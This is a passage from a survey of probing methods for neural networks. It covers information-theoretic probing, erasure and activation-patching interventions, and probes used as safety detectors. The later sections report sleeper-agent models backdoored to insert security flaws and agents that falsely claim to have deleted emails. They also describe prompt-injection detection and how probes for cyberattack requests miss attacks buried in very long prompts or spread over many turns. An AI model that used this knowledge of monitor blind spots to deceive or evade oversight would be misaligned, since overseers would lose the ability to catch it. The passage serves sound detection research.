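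Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the activations, and they doubt that probing for linguistic structure is well grounded. They concede that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously. Hewitt and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same inequality, writing that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

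### Control functions and BERT's gain

Pimentel's team still wanted a baseline, but they objected to control tasks. A control task gives each word a single random tag, so it has none of the ambiguity of real language. A lookup table solves it about as well as anything can, by returning the tag a word had in training and the most common tag for unknown words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although people learn much of a language, such as its vocabulary, by memorising.

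Their alternative, the control function, leaves the labels alone and degrades the activation. The function c works out which word the activation belongs to and replaces the activation with a fixed embedding of that word, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

In practice, as Hewitt and colleagues note, this is the familiar subtraction of a word-embedding baseline under a new interpretation. Pimentel and colleagues applied it to a multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For every estimate they trained 50 multilayer probes with different settings and kept the one with the lowest loss on the validation set. Some of their results, in bits, with fastText as the baseline:

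| Task | Entropy | Loss with fastText | Loss with BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Grammatical relation, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Grammatical relation, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

On parts of speech, BERT had a positive gain in only five of the eleven languages, and the largest, in Korean, was 8.8 percent of the entropy. The other task was to label the relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. The gain on that task was positive in every language, from 1.2 percent in Turkish to 12.2 percent in English. Pimentel's team concluded that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does. Dividing by the total entropy is a harsh measure, though, since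 BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText had left about English relations.

The negative gains are a bigger problem. Removing context can't add information, so the true gain is never below zero. The Turkish figure must mean that the probe on BERT's activations was further from the true probabilities than the probe on fastText. The difference between two lower bounds is not a bound, so the positive gains could also be too high or too low. Even the best of 50 deep probes gave a number that depended on how easy the activations were to learn from, which the appeal to mutual information was meant to avoid.

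### Are the two controls equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy with the same algebra. A probe's loss equals

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p‖q)

so it can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe fits the task well. The two claims are compatible: a skilled probe can't find information that isn't there, but when two layers differ in loss, the difference may come from either term.

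They then compared the two kinds of control. If researchers measure selectivity by loss instead of accuracy, its error as an estimate of information is

KL(p‖q) − KL(p_c‖q_c) + a constant

where the subscript c marks the control. The error of the gain has the same form without the constant. To show that the remaining differences don't matter, Zhu and Rudzicz assume perfect randomisation, so that the activations reveal nothing about the random labels and the degraded activations reveal nothing about the real ones. The original controls break both assumptions. Activations do reveal random word tags, as *Probing via Prompting* pointed out, and a fastText embedding still carries a lot of information about a word's part of speech. The control term then reflects how badly a probe memorises arbitrary tags in one method and how badly it learns real tags from word embeddings in the other, and these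 need not match.

Their experiments covered more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish. The rank correlation between selectivity and gain, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. These correlations are so low that the two criteria often favour different probes, so they are equivalent at most in their idealised versions. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless describe the result as high agreement, because switching between accuracy and loss within one method gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov accordingly reports the two criteria as almost equivalent.

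### Limiting the data instead of the probe

Pimentel himself soon revised the theory. Mutual information assumes that the reader already knows the true probabilities, whereas a real probe has to learn them from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, therefore define information relative to a learner who has seen a dataset d_N of N labelled examples:

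I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Each term on the right is the learner's average loss on new cases, first without the activation and then with it. The data-processing inequality no longer holds for this quantity, so a network can increase it by putting information into a form that is easier to learn from. The quantity can also be negative. Suppose that without the activation, a learner correctly gives a fair coin even odds. With the activation, after a few misleading examples, it gives the true outcome a probability of 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half. The loss rises from 1 bit to about 1.21, so the quantity is about −0.21 bits.

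Plotting the quantity against N gives a learning curve that starts at zero. With unlimited data, the curve approaches the mutual information if the probe can represent the true probabilities, and otherwise the usable information for that family of probes. Pimentel and Cotterell drew such curves for four languages, with datasets ranging from one example to a whole annotated corpus. On English parts of speech, random word embeddings slowly caught up with fastText as the data grew, as the theory predicts for two embeddings that both identify the word. On English grammatical relations, BERT and its relatives gave negative information when data were scarce, while fastText gave positive information.

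This moves the argument for strong probes much closer to the case for simple ones. Both now measure how easily information can be extracted, but Pimentel and Cotterell limit the number of examples rather than the probe, which they consider arbitrary to restrict. Their own method also involves an arbitrary choice, the prior over the probe's weights. They attribute the negative results to long activations combined with a weak prior, meaning one that places few constraints on those weights, so a different prior could change the early part of the curve.

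### A recent study that varies the probe's strength

The disagreement was still open when Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) described it in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* and tried to guard against both dangers. In image classifiers, they measured how much of a layer's input a probe can reconstruct from the layer's output. Their score, R², is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.

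Their main probe is linear, and a formula gives its best weights exactly. To see what it misses, they add a nonlinear part of increasing size, up to 16 times the width of the layer's output. They also train the larger probes on shuffled targets to see how much they can fit without any real pattern. Before running this check, they set two standards, and the probes failed both. The first required that widening the probe from 4 to 16 times the layer's width change R² by less than 0.01 in at least 80 percent of cases, but only 63 percent met that limit. The second required that the score on shuffled targets stay below 0.1 in at least 90 percent of cases, but it did so in only 58 percent.

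The comparison they cared about, between trained and random layers, was more stable across probes. The difference had the same sign with the linear probe and the widest probe in 18 of 20 cases, and its size typically changed by 0.010. They therefore treat differences below about 0.01 as too small to interpret. By that rule, the average difference is too small to interpret in four of the nine networks trained on the standard ImageNet photographs.

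Spiridonov and colleagues also built toy layers that read tiny black-and-white patches, for which they could compute the information exactly. They had to add noise first, because without it every layer kept all the information. The rank correlation between R² and the true information was 0.85 for linear probes and 0.97 for the best possible probe. When they compared random layers with layers trained on a task, the linear probe identified the more informative layer in 68 percent of pairs and the best possible probe in 90 percent. A researcher who wants to measure the amount of information has good reason to prefer the stronger probe.

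### What would decide between the two views

No probing experiment can decide between strong and simple probes in general, because they measure different things. Advocates of both would be right about Lee and Kondor's agreement test, because the activations contained the information but the network had never compared the two words.

How strong the probe should be depends on what the researcher wants to do with the answer. Someone who stores activations and worries about privacy should assume that someone will read them with the strongest possible probe, and Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations deserve the same legal protection as the text itself. Someone who wants to know what later layers could use needs to limit the probe. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose giving it the same form as the network component that reads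 the activations. They built a probe shaped like one of BERT's attention heads, the units that decide how much each token draws on the others. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical tree. This probe extracted 28.0 of them, while a more restricted version, modelled on earlier probes, extracted only 23. However, none of BERT's actual attention heads produced weights that closely resembled grammatical trees, so the result shows that a head could extract this information but not whether BERT's heads do.

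The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe often doesn't change the conclusion. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones, but the ranking of the models and the rise and fall of accuracy across layers stayed the same. Belinkov found the same pattern in a few earlier studies, though selectivity can reverse a ranking, as it did with ELMo's layers. Training both kinds of probe shows whether the choice matters in a given case. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that a linear probe can't extract, and an experiment on the network itself is needed to test whether the network uses it.

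## The case for requiring interventions

Imagine two language models whose first six layers are identical. The later layers use a sentence's tense to choose verb forms in one model but ignore it in the other. A probe on the sixth layer gets the same score on both models because it receives the same activations. Using a stronger probe, adding a control task or measuring description length wouldn't help, since these methods depend only on the activations and the labels. Probing that layer therefore can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds.

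*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls probing "fundamentally correlational" for this reason. On this view, supporting a claim about how a network works requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect onto a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to chatbots' refusal of harmful requests.

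| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do this layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
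| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Let h be the activation and y the model's response. A probe tests whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). An intervention compares p(y) with

p(y | do(h := h̃))

where "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to h̃ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. A counterfactual question starts from one prompt x₀ and its actual outcome, and asks which h̃ would have changed that outcome.

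Showing that an activation causes a behavior requires an intervention, because the two may be associated only through a common cause. Suppose an early layer detects the word "explosive", and this information reaches both the activation under study and, by a separate route, the layers that produce the refusal. A probe on the activation will predict refusals well, but changing the activation won't affect whether the model refuses.

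Intervention falls short of the top rung because it can show that changing a component is sufficient to produce a refusal, but not whether another component might have produced the refusal anyway. Counterfactuals are in one respect easier to study in networks than in medicine, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed and what the altered activation represents. Joshi and colleagues, who also audited published papers for claims that go beyond their evidence, consider counterfactual guarantees exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

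### Networks encode properties they don't need

The concern about unused information would matter little if networks kept only what their task required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks do this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier researchers had probed networks trained on this task for properties such as tense and treated high probe accuracy as a clue to what the networks relied on.

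Ravichander's team built a training set in which tense couldn't help a network tell one answer from another. From a collection of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every object, was singular. They trained the same networks on these sets and, for comparison, on equally large samples of the unrestricted data. They then froze all the networks and probed them with Conneau's sentences, in which tense and number vary.

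The results for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence were typical. The baseline is 50 percent throughout.

| Property | Pretrained embeddings, property varies | Pretrained embeddings, property constant | Random embeddings, property varies | Random embeddings, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
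| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making a property useless barely changed the probe's accuracy. With pretrained word embeddings, accuracy differed by at most 2.7 points between the two training sets for all four networks and all three properties. Much of the information came from the embeddings, since accuracy fell sharply when the networks started from random embeddings. But accuracy stayed above the baseline and was still about the same whether or not the property had varied in training.

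The team's automatic tense labels agreed with Conneau's only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the restricted data. There is little sign that these sentences helped the networks, though. On past-tense test pairs, the averaging network scored 65.1 percent after training on the restricted data and 63.5 percent after training on the mixed sample.

A second experiment used artificial strings so that the task's requirements were clear. The network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. In half of the strings, the team inserted a c at a random position after the first letter, where it was irrelevant to the answer. Probes could still detect the c well above chance. When the team made the network smaller, its accuracy held steady but the probes got worse, which suggests that networks with more capacity than they need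 are more likely to keep irrelevant information.

### Amnesic probing

Knowing that a network can encode a useless property doesn't tell us which properties a given network uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried to find out by erasing one property at a time from BERT's activations. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse once that information is gone. The procedure has five steps:

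1. Save BERT's final activations for a large sample of tokens and label each token with the property.
2. Fit a linear probe to predict the property.
3. Remove from every activation the part that lies along the probe's direction.
4. Fit a new probe to the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe scores within one point of the majority baseline.
5. Pass the altered activations to BERT's output layer and measure how its word predictions have changed.

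For a probe with a single weight vector w, the third step is

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

where w·h is the weighted sum that the probe computes. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 1), then w·h is 7 and w·w is 2, so h′ is (3, 4) − 3.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5). The probe's weighted sum is now zero, as it will be for every other activation after the same treatment, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. The vectors for which a probe's weighted sums are all zero make up its null space, and the repeated procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. The repetition is necessary because several directions may predict the same property. Erasing 12 broad parts of speech took 22 rounds and removed 264 directions from activations of 768 numbers.

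Any damage to the activations might hurt BERT's predictions, whatever information it removed, so Elazar's team removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives percentages for the version of the task where the input includes the word to be predicted. BERT got about 94 percent of words right before any removal.

| Property | Majority baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
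|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries about 25 points better than the baseline, but erasing the boundaries made BERT's predictions very slightly better. For named entities, probes beat the baseline by only 7 points, yet erasing them made BERT's predictions almost 11 points worse. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, and the number of directions removed varied widely, so the effects aren't strictly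 comparable. The phrase boundary results still show that a decodable property can make almost no difference to the output.

The evidence that BERT uses a property is strongest for parts of speech. Erasing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did, and the errors fit the loss of that information. In the harder version of the task, which hides the word to be predicted, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 percent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. BERT began to predict content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and". When the team added the correct parts of speech back and retrained the output layer, most of the lost accuracy returned.

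The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because removing any 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly all the information. With the word hidden, erasing grammatical relations and removing random directions both left BERT with 4.7 percent accuracy, which by the team's own rule is no evidence that BERT uses those relations.

Erasure also gave different results from probing about where BERT uses information. With the word hidden, erasing broad parts of speech did the most harm around the third layer and at the twelfth, although probes could read them accurately only toward the last layers. Looking only for the layer with the most accurate probe would therefore have missed the importance of the third.

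The procedure removes only what linear probes can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a property after it was erased. Even if erasing a property at the final layer has no effect, BERT may have used it in earlier layers, which is how Elazar and colleagues tentatively explain their phrase-boundary result.

### A probe that improved a network

Two years earlier, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had used probes to improve a network's behavior in *Under the Hood*. They studied a recurrent language model that often failed to match verbs to their subjects when other nouns came between them. Their probes predicted from its activations whether the main verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the model went on to choose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, so the team intervened there.

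They paused the model just after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and moved the activation a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error:

h′ = h − 0.5 ∇L

Here L is the probe's error and ∇L is the direction of change in h that increases it fastest. The model then processed the rest of the sentence normally. For the sentence beginning "An official estimate issued in 2003", it had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but after the change it gave "suggests" a clearly higher one. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent over the whole test, and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. The model's predictions for other words hardly changed.

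The gain shows that the later steps of the computation respond to the direction the probe found. If the probe had picked up an accidental pattern that the model ignored, we would not expect moving the activation along that direction to favour the right verb. The gain doesn't show that the model could have done better by itself, because the researchers supplied the correct answer. This result is compatible with the one on phrase boundaries, because some probes find information that a network uses and others don't, and it took an intervention to tell which was which.

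### Swapping instead of erasing

Erasure tests whether a network needs some information. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests a more specific hypothesis about what the information does. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, and replaces part of the base's activation with the matching part from the source. If that part stores a particular variable, the output should change as if only that variable had changed.

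Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its activation has two numbers, each a mixture of both inputs:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q  
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The base input is p = 0, q = 1, with activations (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input is p = 1, q = 1, with activations (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ stored p, copying h₁ from the source into the base should change the output to "true". But the resulting activations are (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, so the output is still "false".

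The variable p is there, but it lies along the direction u = (0.94, 0.34) and not in either number alone. To swap only the part along a direction u of length one, the researcher computes

h′ = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base) u

In the example, u·h equals p, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base and gives (0.60, 1.28). These coordinates sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

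In a large network, nobody knows u in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following and works out what that algorithm would output after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the direction, or a set of several directions, until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network itself stays frozen. A probe finds the direction that best predicts labels, whereas DAS finds the direction that best produces the expected changes in output when altered. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many directions a variable needs, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error.

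Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. They hypothesised that the network first checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. At the first layer, swaps along the best set of directions matched this algorithm every time, while the best result they found by swapping the original, unrotated numbers was a 73 percent match. They measured these scores on the same swaps they used to find the directions.

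Two of their other results show that a successful swap needs careful interpretation. They trained BERT to judge sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and found directions that seemed to store whether one word implies the other. The swaps matched the algorithm perfectly. But they could also split these directions into two parts, one for each word's identity, with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. BERT had stored the two words side by side, so swapping both also swapped their relation. The intervention correctly showed that the information affects the output, but the label "implies" was wrong for what BERT stored at that point.

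Like a large probe, DAS can be too flexible. When Geiger's team applied it to networks with random weights, it failed on small ones, as it should. But its accuracy rose above chance when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because such a layer has so many random directions that some happen to have the desired effect.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers of cognitive science had long argued that carrying information isn't enough to make something a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available where it was printed. The map doesn't represent the ink, because nobody who navigates with it uses that information.

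Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into three criteria that a researcher can test:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A probe that predicts it well on new inputs shows this.
- **Use.** The network uses that information for its task. To test this, the researcher makes the property harder to read from the activation, leaves other properties alone, and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way.
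- **Misrepresentation.** The activation can get the property wrong. To test this, the researcher corrects the property in a case where the network failed and checks that the output improves.

Erasing a property is evidence that a model used it only if the predictions change in the expected way, not if they merely get worse. Suppose a model gives "is" a 99 percent chance and "are" 1 percent after a singular subject. If erasing the subject's grammatical number makes the chances equal, the model was probably using number. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, its prediction may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural. Erasing parts of speech from BERT had the expected effect, since the network lost track of where function words belong.

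The concept of misrepresentation lets us explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, correcting the part of speech inside the network should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Giulianelli's experiment comes close to such a test, although it used only one probe for each activation and didn't check that other properties were unaffected. Yetman also requires a representation to play a causal role in behavior, but doesn't include misrepresentation among the conditions.

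Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, and admits that experiments can only approximate them, partly because nobody can check every other property. The tests still need probes, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract a property. The researcher therefore trains several plausible probes as stand-ins for those layers, and counts the property as harder to extract only if it becomes harder for all of them. They also use other probes to check that the remaining properties have stayed the same, so the intervention can only be as reliable as the probes.

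### When presence is the whole question

The case for interventions applies only to claims about how a network works. Someone who plans to feed a network's activations into a new system wants to know what information that system could extract from them. It doesn't matter for this purpose why the information is there or whether the original network used it. Ravichander and colleagues accept this use of probing, and Joshi and colleagues say that the right rung depends on the researcher's goal. Pimentel's team defines probing as estimating how much information the activations contain, and an intervention would answer a different question.

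Probes can also save work for people who want to know what a network uses. Intervening on every part of a large model would take a lot of computation, so Harding suggests using probes to choose where to intervene. If a strong probe fails to find a property, that can rule the property out, as Elazar's team point out, since a network can't use information that its activations lack. But as the results for BERT's third layer showed, a network may not use a property where it is easiest to read.

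The harder case is a probe meant to be used as a detector, for example to flag deceptive answers, because its user may care only that it works. Joshi and colleagues reply that a method that works on one dataset may fail on another, and that in safety-critical settings people need to know why it works and when it will stop working. Causal knowledge could help with this, but an intervention also supports conclusions only under the conditions in which it was tried, so a detector that passed every causal test on familiar prompts would still need testing on unfamiliar ones.

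## The case for judging a probe by what it detects

Some researchers judge a probe by how well it detects a state or behavior in a running model, such as an attempt to cheat on a task. For that purpose, the probe has to predict well on new cases but need not reveal a mechanism. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose a disease from a substance in the blood that plays no part in causing it, as long as the substance reliably appears in people with the disease.

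On this view, several earlier objections are weaker. It doesn't matter whether the network uses the information, or whether a large probe did some of the computation itself. Gupta's probe, which predicted countries' calling codes from their location, would work well for any new country whose code followed geography. Relying on a correlated property is a problem only when the correlation no longer holds, as has happened with some probes for harmful requests on new datasets.

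Probes also cost little to run, because they reuse activations the model has already computed. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of running a system if the second model is as capable as the first.

### From scores to alarms

A detector gives each case a score, and its user raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of real cases that set off an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false-positive rate for every threshold. It equals the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two real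 cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The real case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 0.8 catches one real case with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.5 catches both but also flags one harmless case.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common the real cases are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is real, and a probe has 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are real and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9 percent. In general, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

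precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of cases that are real. On a test set with equal numbers of real and harmless cases, the same probe would be right in 99 percent of its alarms.

Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 100 real cases would still leave precision at 9 percent. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. Even at 9 percent precision, the probe could be useful for screening, because it would reduce the number of cases someone has to check from 100,000 to 1,094, but letting it block users automatically would be a bad idea.

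A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. If 1 percent of harmless cases score above every real case and the other 99 percent score below every real case, AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches a real case also flags that 1 percent.

### Catching sleeper agents

One of the best-known successes of this approach is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. The company had trained "sleeper agent" models to have a hidden behavior. In the main example, the model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from the model's activations on the prompt whether it was about to show the hidden behavior.

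They made a detector from just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran the texts through the sleeper agent, saved the activation of the last token at a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

u = h("no") − h("yes")

The score for a new prompt x was the weighted sum u·h(x), again using the last token. Neither text mentioned years, code or security flaws, and the detector scored each prompt before the model began its answer. Its AUROC was 0.993, and similar questions also gave values above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other hidden behaviors, such as insulting the user.

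The researchers then looked for reasons to doubt the result. The method found nothing in the model before its sleeper-agent training, as it should. Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse detectors, but questions with an obvious answer and no connection to danger did almost as well as the original questions, with an AUROC of up to 0.987. Most of the 1,000 random directions they tried were poor detectors, but the best reached 0.953.

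Selecting the best of 1,000 directions on the test data inflates its score, but such a high score still suggests that the two kinds of prompts were unusually easy to separate. Further analysis supported this by showing that, in the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated safe prompts from dangerous ones. Activations for other questions barely differed along it, even though their prompts contained the same two years, so the direction seems to reflect the coming misbehavior and not merely the date.

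Anthropic's researchers warned that this clear separation might be an artifact of how they had inserted the behavior. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might show no such separation. The experiment shows that a probe can detect a hidden behavior without examples of it, but not how often this will work on behaviors that nobody planted.

### High AUROC, few detections

Later studies have measured how many cases a probe catches when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on records of AI agents doing everyday tasks under pressure, such as clearing out an inbox. In some runs the agent made a false report, such as claiming to have deleted emails that were still there. A probe for these false reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 1 percent of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2 percent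 and all 37 at 5 percent.

These false-positive rates are per turn, and an agent may take many turns on one task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula for the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent opportunities, each with false-positive rate p:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe has a 5 percent false alarm rate per turn, a harmless ten-turn task has a 40 percent chance of setting off an alarm. At 1 percent per turn, a twenty-turn task has an 18 percent chance. These figures treat turns as independent, which real turns are not, so the true chances may be lower. Still, a user whose task is interrupted by each false alarm needs to know the rate per task.

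Gao also tested probes on prompt injection, in which text returned by a tool contains instructions meant to hijack an agent. The probes read the agent's activations just after it received the text and predicted whether it would obey. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but with a threshold that allowed for 5 percent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. For other probes, thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10 percent produced 19 to 20 percent on the test set, because the harmless cases used to choose the thresholds differed from those in the test set.

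Choosing a threshold can also take a lot of data. Suppose a researcher sets it at the highest score among m harmless cases. The true false-positive rate will exceed 5 percent only if all m fall among the lowest-scoring 95 percent of harmless cases, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. To get that probability below 5 percent, the researcher needs at least 59 independent cases. Limiting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent, as in the rare-event example, would take nearly 3,000. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold.

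Probes can still be useful at low false-positive rates. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, a text-based classifier caught 38 percent of them at a 5 percent false-positive rate, and adding a probe raised this to 64 percent. For prompt injection, adding a probe to a text-based monitor did not improve detection. A fair test therefore compares a probe with another detector that reads the same conversation, and the result varies with the task.

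Improving AUROC can even make the alarms worse. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically for low false-positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent setting, recall rose from 78 to 81 percent and false alarms fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent. A version aimed at the 5 percent setting failed, so the test shows that AUROC and alarm quality can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't establish a reliable way to train probes.

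A threshold that works can also stop working when the developer updates the model. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking and AUROC stay unchanged, but many more harmless cases cross the old threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that real updates not meant to affect safety changed the false-positive rate but had little effect on AUROC. Checking AUROC after each update missed most of the failures, while estimating the false-positive rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them.

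### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind faced these problems when it built probes for Gemini, its main language model. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble legitimate security work. Kramár and colleagues trained them mostly on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of prompts that differed from the training data. Some test prompts contained nearly a million tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

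The standard linear probe failed almost completely on these. It scores each token and takes the average,

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ

where hⱼ is the activation of token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens scores +10 per token, and the rest of a million-token prompt scores −1 per token. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. The request has disappeared into the average.

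Taking the highest token score instead would solve this problem, but in a million harmless tokens, one is likely to score high by accident. The design that Google DeepMind selected for further work averages the scores within windows of ten neighboring tokens, giving some tokens more weight than others, and takes the highest average. With equal weights, a stray token at +5 surrounded by tokens at −1 gives a window average of −0.4, while a window inside the harmful request still scores +10.

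The results followed this logic. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
| Probe using highest token scores | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 |
| Selected probe, highest window average | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
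| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but after training on short prompts it still missed most long attacks. The same kind of probe did well once its training included long prompts, so the activations already contained the necessary information. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so the team looked for designs that didn't need it. Another version of the highest-token probe flagged only 8 percent of harmless long prompts, which is still far too many for ordinary traffic.

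No classifier did best on every kind of prompt, and the selected probe still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. Which classifier is best overall therefore depends on how much each kind of error matters. When choosing thresholds, the team gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare.

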